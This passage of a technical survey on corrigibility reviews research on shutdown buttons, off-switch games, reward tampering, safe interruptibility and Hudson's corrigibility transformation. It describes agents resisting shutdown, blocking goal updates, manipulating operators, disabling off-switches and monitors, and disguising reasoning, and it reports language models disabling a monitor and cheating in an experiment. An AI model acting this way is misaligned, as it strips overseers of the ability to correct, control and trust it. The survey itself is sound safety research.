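The button and the correction term are at risk too. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, notes that an indifferent agent has no motive to protect the button and may dismantle it for raw materials. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, study a correction that an agent receives when it switches from one reward to another, and acknowledge that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the new reward, which should make the correction more stable.

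Holtman argues that his design meets all five of the 2015 requirements, including the one about subagents. He attributes part of the earlier failure to Soares and colleagues' choice to put the utility function outside the simulated world. Nothing could alter it there, so their agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world. His agent chooses again at every step and uses its current reward function to judge what its later selves will do, which makes it a sophisticated agent. With the correction in place, the agent didn't lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power shown for the car factory.

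Holtman's proofs cover only worlds that he calls non-hostile. In one simulation, a stranger offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent accepts an offer of six and goes back to lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it requires 5,006 cars, but Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make an agent devote extensive resources to guarding against unlikely accidents such as meteorite strikes. The agent will also press or disable the button if doing so increases that step's output by 1%.

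Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the design has trouble with agents aware of their own place in the world. Holtman's model includes the reward function but, as he acknowledges, leaves out the rest of the agent's computing machinery. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still calls it an unsolved problem to build an agent that is stably indifferent to correction.

### Obedience when nobody was going to ask

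*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) addresses what designers should try to prove, given these failures. In its model, the agent acts, a human requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent acts again. The agent counts as shut down only if all its subagents stop too. The model also includes the human's own utility, where 0 is neutral.

They define obedience in two ways. An agent is obedient *under intervention* if

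P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1,

and obedient *on distribution* if

P(request and no shutdown) = 0.

An agent that makes sure nobody ever requests shutdown meets the second definition automatically, even if it has lost the ability to shut down. The first definition rules this out, because it covers what would happen if a request came anyway.

Obedience on distribution is an on-path guarantee, since it covers every request that can occur under the policy. Obedience under intervention is stronger because it covers a request at every point the policy can reach, including points where the human would never make one. But it isn't an every-history guarantee, because everything before the request still has to follow the policy. Neither definition covers what the agent will do if a fault that is impossible in the model disconnects the switch.

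An obedient agent could still talk people out of asking, or make itself so indispensable that they can't afford to ask. Carey and Everitt therefore call a policy shutdown instructable only if it is obedient under intervention and meets two further conditions:

- It ensures *vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can see, shutting down is better for them than letting the agent continue. This has to hold with probability 1, so it is an on-path guarantee.
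- It is *cautious*: if the agent shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least 0. This is an average guarantee.

A policy with all three properties provably gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. A policy is *weakly* shutdown instructable if it is obedient only on distribution.

Vigilance depends on what the agent will do later. A naive agent may intend to follow its current plan but later replace it. Operators who relied on that plan might see no reason to press the button when they should, so re-planning can undermine vigilance even if the agent would obey every request.

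Carey and Everitt's Proposition 16 gives four conditions under which utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable policy:

1. Whenever the agent's first action is the best one for normal work, given that no request comes, the human remains vigilant.
2. After any such first action, the agent can still obey every request that might occur.
3. Under every policy, a request and the absence of one both have some chance of happening.
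4. Every policy is cautious.

The designers also need a large enough penalty in U_S for failing to shut down. The second condition assumes that the heavy machinery problem doesn't arise, and the first assumes that an agent focused on its task won't mislead anyone. For tasks with many steps, Carey and Everitt suggest treating each step as a separate problem in which all earlier decisions make up the first action. The four conditions then have to hold at every step. If the agent also recalculated the compensation at each step, it would overwrite the old figure, and such overwriting is what gave the sophisticated agent a reason to build its device.

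Causal indifference gives a stronger guarantee under weaker assumptions. By Proposition 17, it ensures full shutdown instructability, including obedience under intervention, if some obedient policy exists and the policies that are best by the causal formula ensure vigilance and are cautious.

Utility indifference and causal indifference both fail in their counterexample. The human is equally likely to want the agent shut down or kept running and, if left alone, asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. The agent can first manipulate the human, which increases its normal reward but may stop the human from asking for a shutdown they want. A utility-indifferent agent manipulates the human and then follows the human's instructions. When the human wanted a shutdown but didn't ask, the human's utility is −4. The human's average utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had simply shut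 down. The causally indifferent agent chooses the same policy.

The agent in this example obeys every request. It manipulates the human because this helps it in its normal work, not to avoid a request. It prefers to manipulate from the start, so resolute, naive and sophisticated versions of the agent all behave the same way.

Carey and Everitt propose a different algorithm, which maximises reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as explicit constraints. It always returns a shutdown instructable policy if one exists. But vigilance and caution are defined by what is good for the human, so applying the algorithm directly requires knowing the human's true utility function. As they point out, designers who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

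## The off-switch game: deference that fades as the agent learns

Designers rarely know the human's true utility function. Assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), make the agent uncertain about it too. The agent's only goal is to maximise the human's utility, and the human knows more about that utility, so the agent has a reason to let the human decide whether to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that such an agent will leave its off-switch alone under certain conditions. But it does so because it is uncertain, and its uncertainty shrinks as it works.

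### What the agent gains by asking

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off-switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

If the robot decides alone, the best it can get is the larger of E[U] and 0. A rational human lets it act only when U is not negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring is therefore

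E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, because the human can choose the better option for each value of U, while the robot has to make one choice for all of them. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be positive but could also be negative.

Suppose the database agent is deciding whether to merge two sets of customer records. The merge is worth +10 if the operators want it and −10 if they don't, with equal odds. Acting and switching off are both worth 0 on average, and asking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent gains 5 by asking. It then reads some old emails that raise the chance that the operators want the merge to 95%. Acting is now worth 9 and asking 9.5, so the gain has fallen to 0.5. If the agent became certain, the gain would be 0, and the agent might or might not ask.

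So far, asking has had no downside. If each question took up operators' time worth 1, the agent would ask at the start but not after reading the emails. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) points out that people might prefer this, since a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be practically useless.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the operators give the wrong answer 10% of the time, and let p be the chance that they want the merge. The two options are worth

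asking: 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 1

acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

These are equal at p = 0.9. Above that, the agent merges the records without asking. (Below 0.1, it switches itself off without asking.)

| Chance the operators want the merge | Act | Ask, no mistakes | Ask, 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

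When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent stops asking once its confidence exceeds the human's reliability. A larger possible loss makes it ask for longer. If the loss from an unwanted merge were 100 instead of 10, the agent would keep asking until it was 98.9% sure the merge was wanted. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief and allows the human's error rate to differ between good and bad actions.

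Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of U will defer only to a perfectly rational human. They don't regard every refusal to defer as a fault. For example, they say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

An agent may not need much evidence to reach that point. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have a robot learn how much butter a cook likes in risotto by seeing which of two amounts she prefers. After 30 comparisons, its estimate reproduces her preferences. They also find that a robot assisting an imperfect human will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about that person's utility.

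Even a small rate of user error can make an agent stop deferring. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like a certain hotel. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking her first has an expected value of 40.5 if she always answers correctly. The assistant therefore stops asking if she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time.

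According to Neth, this doesn't conflict with I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility agent worse off on average, because an agent that defers gets information but also has to do what the human tells it. If the assistant could hear her answer and then decide for itself, listening would not make it worse off on average. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she answered.

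### Why re-planning isn't to blame

Suppose the database agent knows from the start that it will find evidence that is right 95% of the time before it has to decide about the merge. The operators still make mistakes 10% of the time. A policy of always asking is worth 4. A policy of merging after favourable evidence and switching itself off after unfavourable evidence is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5. So under the best policy ex ante, the agent stops deferring once it has the evidence.

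The agent aims to maximise the operators' utility throughout, and only its estimate of that utility changes, so the consistency theorem applies. The resolute, naive and sophisticated agents therefore all stop asking at the same point. Making the agent resolute doesn't help the designers here, and the agent would have no reason to use a commitment device.

The guarantee fails because the game contains only one decision by the robot. A proof that an agent with even odds will ask covers only its first decision, so designers can't rely on it at step 50. If the human never makes mistakes, asking about the merge remains at least as good as acting, whatever the agent learns, though adding more rounds to the game can still cause problems.

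Freedman and Gleave give an example with 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action is bad, but shutting down would give up 99 rounds in which it might do something useful. Instead of shutting down, it does nothing for one round and then proposes the other action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by also letting the human answer "wait". An order to shut down then implies that nothing the robot could do is worthwhile, so the robot has no reason to stay on.

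Neth identifies a case in which it could matter whether the agent is sophisticated or naive. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, but exact updating is too hard to compute in many realistic problems. An agent that knows it might misread the answer can have good reason to avoid even free information. A sophisticated agent could therefore decide not to ask, while a naive agent that assumed its later reasoning would be correct would still ask.

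Designers could try to keep the agent uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

An agent that expects to learn more may have reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that considers three goals equally likely to be right. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button, and concludes that this goal was wrong.

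Suppose fully achieving the right goal is worth 100 and a compromise between the two remaining goals is worth 50. If the AI shuts down, the humans will pursue the right goal themselves and achieve 70, so shutting down is better than compromising. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, and achieve 100.

The database agent has a similar option if its operators make mistakes. At the start, asking is worth 4, while disabling the switch and waiting for the evidence is worth 4.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the robot learns about U only from the human's decision. They write that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable its off-switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

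Arbital considers designing the AI to believe that it can't discover the right goal by observation. But the AI defers only because it thinks human behaviour reflects the right goal. If it can learn about that goal from someone pressing the button, it can also learn about it from much of what people do at other times.

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this problem between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replies that staying on to observe is itself an action, which the agent should propose and let people refuse unless it is sure the action is harmless. He also argues that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a prior probability of zero. If the agent settled on a goal under which people got 99.9% of the possible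 value, they would probably still do far better than on their own.

Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the agent's best guess far from human values. With a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the agent off, but it still wouldn't let people do so.

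Alexander declines to judge between them but suggests that they disagree about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. If that can't happen, Russell's reply seems right, because a well-specified agent stops deferring only when deference has no value left. At 95%, the operators are better off on average if the agent doesn't ask them. But designers want an off-switch mainly in case they have specified something wrongly, and Russell assumes in his reply that they haven't.

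### When the prior or the reward is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot's reward function may contain a programming error. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a wrong sign in the reward function, so that the robot counts the −50 outcome as +54.

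The faulty robot prefers the risky action in both cases. Shutting down never looks best to it, so it treats an order to shut down as one of the human's rare mistakes. More evidence about which case it is in doesn't correct this, because the error is in how it values the cases. In 5% of runs it causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even the best possible result in the other runs can't make up for that.

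If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and then shutting the robot down if it takes the risky path. But if the robot can reach the same result by a route where nobody can shut it down, the faulty version takes that route. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failures.

A trial period may not reveal the fault. Under one proposal, the robot follows orders for a fixed number of steps and then checks whether its model predicts those orders accurately. If the model does, the robot starts acting on its own judgement; otherwise, it keeps deferring to the human. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It predicts every order perfectly during the trial, then performs the bad action at every step afterwards. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore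 shutdown orders permanently.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that designers can verify separately and that overrides everything else. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid it, even if its prior or reward function is wrong. He thinks it is feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but doesn't construct one.

### What the human can't see

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. By step 50, the database agent has read logs and emails that its operators haven't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation and finds that an agent may avoid giving even a perfectly rational human the chance to switch it off.

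In their main example, an AI has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the human gives the same answers and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. The AI bypasses the human when it has legacy code because she can't see what kind of code it is and would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works.

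Garber and colleagues prove that some optimal policy always defers if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that some optimal policy never defers if the AI knows everything the human knows. An agent that learns enough during an episode could move from the first case to the second. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks before running code if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking if she can see the whole number.

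One remedy is for the agent to report everything it has observed, since some optimal policy then always defers, but a limited report can make matters worse. These results concern only a single round. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) also gives each side private information, but it leaves out physical changes that carry over from one decision to the next, so it can't represent an agent whose early work makes a later shutdown more harmful.

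In a single round, Nayebi's agent waits for approval regardless of how confident it is or what each side knows, because it weights deference above its task. But as *The Veto Variable* notes, Milli and colleagues showed that an agent with a good model of an imperfect human's preferences can serve that person better than one that always obeys. If operators are wrong 10% of the time, Nayebi's agent would still ask about the merge at 95% confidence, leaving them worse off by 0.5 on average.

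## Agents whose goals may be changed while they act

Operators may want to correct an agent by changing its goal without switching it off, perhaps because they specified the old goal wrongly or have changed their minds. An agent that accepts such updates violates the first premise of the consistency theorem, because its utility function at step 50 may differ from the one it started with. It can therefore abandon its plan halfway through even if it reasons perfectly. What it does before the update depends on whether it expects the update.

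### Ignoring a change of goal or planning for it

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose reward function is a program that the user can update and the agent might alter. An ordinary agent may have a reason to rewrite the program to get more reward. To remove that reason, Everitt and colleagues have the agent evaluate every possible future with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing directly by rewriting the program.

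The agent still has to predict what it will do after its reward function is updated. A sophisticated, or "TI-considering", agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) predicts that it will follow the new reward function. A naive, or "TI-ignoring", agent acts as if it will control all its later actions and still judge them by the current reward function.

Suppose the database agent's goal is to move every record, and doing so is worth 10. At step 50 the operators will replace this goal with moving only current customers' records. That result is worth 2 under the old goal. The agent can block the update, but doing so subtracts 1 from its total value.

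| Agent | Value it expects without blocking | Value it expects if it blocks | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (ignoring) | 10 | 9 | Lets the update through, then follows the new goal |
| Sophisticated (considering) | 2 | 9 | Blocks the update |
| Resolute | 10 | 9 | Lets the update through, then carries on with its old plan |

Only the naive agent is corrigible here, and only because its prediction is wrong. The sophisticated agent gives up 1 to gain 8, and would do so as long as the chance of an update was above 1 in 8. A proof that the resolute agent leaves the update mechanism alone would be correct, but the update would have no effect.

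Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid world where the agent should push diamonds into a goal area and keep rocks out. Its initial reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks. The user corrects the function when the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary reward-maximising agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. The considering agent avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks. The ignoring agent does not avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

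They prove that an ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, assuming that the function does not directly affect the rest of the world and that it scores only states of the world, not its own contents. The first assumption fails if, for example, the agent could change its goal to convince others that it will cooperate. Under the further assumption that the function reveals nothing about how the world will develop, they prove that a considering agent's only possible incentive is to preserve the function.

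The proof for the ignoring agent survives re-planning because it applies again at each step, to whatever reward function the agent then has. But the proof covers only incentives. If the connection that carries updates also slowed down the copying, and cutting it would save 0.1 in reward, the ignoring agent would cut it. Nor would the agent give up reward to repair a broken connection or keep out an attacker's update. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

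Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that can plan for updates without resisting them. It pursues the reward function that the user *would* have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid world, that policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the function, so it collects diamonds. Nothing it does can change what would have happened under the harmless policy, so its goal is fixed and re-planning gives it no reason to resist updates. However, it treats an actual update only as evidence about the hypothetical one, and it may seek more evidence than people are willing to give. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

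### Learning from interruptions

The ignoring agent accepts updates only while it stays naive. Hu and Zhou showed that a naive agent can come to behave like a sophisticated one by learning from earlier rounds. Whether people's interventions have that effect depends on the agent's learning rule.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) study interruptions in which an operator presses a button and a separate policy temporarily chooses the agent's actions. They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it during learning, its behaviour approaches what would be best if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important. If people shut it down and carry it in whenever it rains, it may learn to stay inside.

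The proof uses a smaller example with two places. In the first, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 a step, or earn 1 by moving to the second. In the second, it earns 1 a step unless an operator interrupts, in which case it earns 0 and has to go back. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. If operators interrupt half of the time, moving is worth only about 1.63, so an agent that takes interruptions into account stays where it is.

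Two standard learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, come to opposite conclusions. Both keep an estimate of the value of each action in each place, and after each step they adjust the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

```
Q-learning:  reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
Sarsa:       reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)
```

Suppose the agent moves to the second place and an operator interrupts it. Q-learning's target for the move is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without the interruption. Sarsa uses the forced action, which earns 0 and leads back to a place worth 1.8. That action is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, so Sarsa's target for the move is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. Enough interruptions bring Sarsa's estimate for moving below 1.8, and from then on the agent no longer leaves the first place.

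Q-learning is naive because it assumes the agent will always take the best action next. Sarsa learns from the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is forced, which makes it sophisticated about interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by updating its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

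The guarantee describes what the agent learns in the limit, so it doesn't tell us what a partly trained agent will do at step 50. The proof also requires the agent to keep exploring, so the agent obeys each press of the button only with some probability, which rises towards 1 as training goes on. One schedule that satisfies the proof's conditions is 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. The agent also doesn't prepare for interruptions. If operators switched it off at 2 a.m. every night, they would want it to save its work first, but Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

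Whether a learning method ignores interruptions depends on whether the forced actions enter its calculation. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) instead attributes the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being "off-policy", meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another, and Sarsa being "on-policy". But in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) show that a version of Sarsa that draws its next action from its own policy ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does, even though it is still on-policy.

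By this test, the riskiest methods are those that try out whole policies and keep whichever earns the most reward, such as evolution strategies. Langlois and Everitt find that these methods, like ordinary Sarsa, can favour policies that disable an off-switch in advance. They can also favour policies that look harmless to an overseer who inspects them but are not. In effect, these methods search for the best policy ex ante, counting interruptions as part of the environment. Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, also adjust a whole policy, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes them as not safely interruptible without modification.

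Langlois and Everitt point out that training an agent to disregard changes to its actions has a drawback too, because the agent will also fail to notice and avoid damage to itself.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson proposes an agent that can predict updates correctly and still accept them. In the motivating example, an agent walks to a target and has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off the direct path disables these requests. If the agent can refuse requests, it walks straight to the target and refuses any it receives. If the designers forbid refusal, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger requests. Hudson's three-step transformation turns almost any goal into one that avoids all three problems.

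1. The designers give the agent a free and effective way to refuse updates. Each action now comes in two versions, one that refuses any update sent during the action and one that accepts it. The agent no longer has a reason to pay for other ways of preventing updates.
2. For each action, the agent predicts how much reward it would earn under the original goal, now and later, if it took the action and refused updates.
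3. The designers then give it a new goal. Its score for an action is the prediction from step 2, whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. It receives the score before it carries out the action, and it cares only about the score for the present step.

With a bonus of 0.5, the database agent's options look like this:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
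|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept updates | 2 | 10.5 |
| Block the channel and refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Block the channel and accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |

The original goal favours refusing, and the new goal favours working and accepting. The prediction in step 2 treats the agent as if it still had the original goal, would pursue it until an update replaced it, and would then follow the replacement. A sophisticated agent with the original goal would make the same prediction. The forecast that an update would reduce the value to 2 is correct, but it does no harm because the new goal never uses that number.

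Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if updates sent through the approved channels never took effect. The main theorem states that the transformed goal is corrigible in every state. Until the first update request, the agent also does as well on the original goal as an agent that pursues it directly. The theorem assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival, and that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal.

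A corrigible agent in this sense may still block updates by accident. If cutting the connection added 0.1 to the agent's score, working with the connection cut would score 10.6, and the agent would cut it, as the ignoring agent would. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and advises designers to build update channels so that disrupting them always lowers the agent's score.

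### What the experiments found

Hudson's first experiment used a grid world with two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting the agent down. One was an approved channel, and the agent was supposed to disable the other. Hudson trained each design 64 times. Agents with the transformed goal accepted the approved shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles were active and in 92% when only the approved tile was active, which is nearly every time a request arrived. Agents of every other design accepted it in less than 10% of runs. When only the unapproved tile was active, agents with the transformed goal reached the target in every run, so they had learned to disable that tile.

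The designers' most obvious alternative is to make agents unable to refuse. In the runs where only the approved tile was active, these agents pressed the button to disable it 80% of the time.

In the second experiment, an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that collected only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted updates 95–98% of the time, compared with about 5% under standard training. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful (96% acceptance), but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid picking fruit under supervision, and took an average of 10 or 11 steps to receive an update, compared with two or three for the transformed agents.

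The third experiment tested three language models on 64 programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor checked the models' reasoning for an intention to cheat and would block the code if it found one. When Hudson told the models that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average. With a prompt based on the transformation, they disabled it in 1%, and the models' attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

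This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the grid worlds. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop to 1% may show only that they followed an instruction. The new prompt also omitted the original's instruction to avoid getting caught, which could explain why the models stopped disguising their reasoning. They still cheated in 92% of cases, so an agent can accept correction and still have a bad goal.

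### Caring only about the present step

The transformed agent can be short-sighted without performing badly because each score already includes a prediction of later reward. The agent just doesn't add later scores on top. Suppose instead that it gave the next step a weight of w. If it accepts the update now, it scores 10.5, and the new goal then leads it to actions that score about 2. If it refuses, it scores 10 now and 10.5 at the next step. Refusing is better when

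10 + 10.5w > 10.5 + 2w,

which is true for any w above about 0.06. A larger bonus raises this threshold but can never bring it up to 1.

Because the agent is short-sighted, the guarantee also depends on it re-planning. At step 0, the agent gives no weight to its score at step 50, so a plan that refuses updates at step 50 ties with one that accepts them. A resolute agent, which fixes its whole plan at step 0, could choose either. Hudson's proof avoids this by requiring the policy to be best in each state according to the goal the agent has in that state. Naive and sophisticated agents both meet this requirement because they choose again at each step and give no weight to later scores.

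Hudson proves that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can be willing to let operators override an action partway through only if its goal rewards the action itself and not its results.

Training is harder, because reinforcement learning adjusts a whole policy. A method that keeps the policies with the highest total score will favour refusal, even if each score was meant to count only for its own step. Here w = 1, and over two steps, refusing and then accepting scores 20.5, compared with 12.5 for accepting first. Langlois and Everitt's warning about searching over whole policies therefore applies to the transformed goal too.

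Hudson's own algorithm credits each action only with its own predicted score, and it adjusts the network only after the agent has taken an action that accepts updates. Hudson argues that this rewards accepting updates over refusing them from the start, even if the trained network doesn't pursue a goal in any clear sense. Hudson also thinks it reasonable to assume that neural networks are short-sighted by default, but doesn't claim certainty. The grid-world results support the algorithm in simple settings, but they don't test a method that selects whole policies. If an agent came to care about its total score, it would have a motive to refuse updates, and it would be able to, because the transformation required the designers to build a way to refuse.

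### Ranked objectives and errors that grow

Nayebi's agent, which ranks deference and access to the switch above its task, has a different protection against tampering with its goals. Its caution term can include a check that compares its set of values with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The agent loses utility if it changes its own values or persuades someone to change them. Because the term penalises differences in both directions, the agent also loses utility if it blocks a change that people were about to make.

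The bound in Nayebi's multi-step theorem soon grows too large to be useful, and the reason lies in how it measures errors. The model error is the largest mistake in the agent's estimate of one round's utility, and the control error is how far its plan falls short of the best one, judged at the start. With γ as the weight of the next round relative to the present one, they combine into

ε = control error + 4 × model error / (1 − γ).

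An agent that acts unsafely loses at least a certain margin of value in that round, even after counting any later gains. But when the plan is evaluated at the start, a loss in round t is discounted to γᵗ of its size. A plan can therefore be nearly optimal when evaluated at the start and still have a high chance of failure in later rounds.

For example, suppose the five terms have weights of 2.2, 1.2, 1.1, 1 and 0.05, task utility ranges from −1 to 1, and any irreversible act incurs the full caution penalty. If γ is 0.05 and the combined error is 0.0001, the theorem limits the chance of failure to 0.07% over one round and 30% over three, but over four rounds the bound exceeds 100%.

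Re-planning helps here. If the agent makes a new plan in every round, and each plan is as accurate from that round on as the first was from the start, the same reasoning shows that the chance of failure is at most 0.07% in each round, and so at most 7% over 100 rounds. The agent still has to be almost as short-sighted as Hudson's, because the theorem's conditions on the margins keep γ low.

The theorem also bounds a gradual loss of control, which Nayebi represents with a meter running from 0 to 1. As long as the agent commits no safety failure, the chance that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Because the meter stops at 1, this bound is never below about 61% for one round or 99.5% for 100, so it gives operators very little assurance.

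### Checking an agent after someone has changed it

An agent that accepts updates could accept one from an attacker. Hudson's agent resists updates sent through unapproved channels, but an attacker might gain access to an approved one. Nayebi asks whether operators could then examine the modified agent and determine whether it will ever resist correction.

He proves that no algorithm can answer this for every possible agent and environment. The proof relies on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish. An agent could run any program in the background and disable its switch if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent would disable its switch could therefore also tell whether any program would finish. The proof doesn't prevent operators from verifying particular agents, or agents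 built to a restricted design.

The operators can also limit the question to a fixed number of steps. Nayebi states that a randomised check can then answer it in a reasonable time without revealing the agent's internal details. But if the check relies on trial runs, it can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one run in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 runs. A check made before the episode also covers only the agent that existed then. If the operators replace the database agent's goal at step 50, they have to check the new agent over the remaining 50 steps.

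## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

If a safety property doesn't depend on an agent's goal, operators don't have to check it again each time the goal changes. Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent should have no preference about when people shut it down, whatever its goal. He reached this proposal by proving why most other agents would interfere with their shutdown, then looking for a premise of the proofs that a designer could safely give up.

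### When an agent reaches for its button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent's choice affects only the chance of a press, which is, say, 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. His first theorem is that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

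The proof has six premises:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It reasons by backward induction. It predicts what it would choose at the next step, after each action and with the button pressed or unpressed, and uses these predictions to value its present options.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself.
- If it is indifferent between two lotteries, shifting probability from one to the other inside a larger lottery leaves it indifferent.
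- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.

The agent uses backward induction, so it treats its three options as lotteries over the same two results. The third and fourth premises imply that each result is equally good whichever option led to it. Preventing a press gives the agent a 90% chance of the result it prefers, so the last premise implies that it will choose that option.

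A sophisticated agent plans by backward induction. A naive agent also looks ahead but predicts its own choices wrongly, so Thornley's view that an agent without backward induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, and could hardly be useful, is too quick. Dropping the premise that the agent uses backward induction wouldn't help the designers much, though, because the trouble comes from the agent's preference for finishing its job over having the shutdown button pressed. A naive database agent with that preference will also try to prevent a press if it expects to finish, and a resolute agent with the same preference will put that step in its plan at the start.

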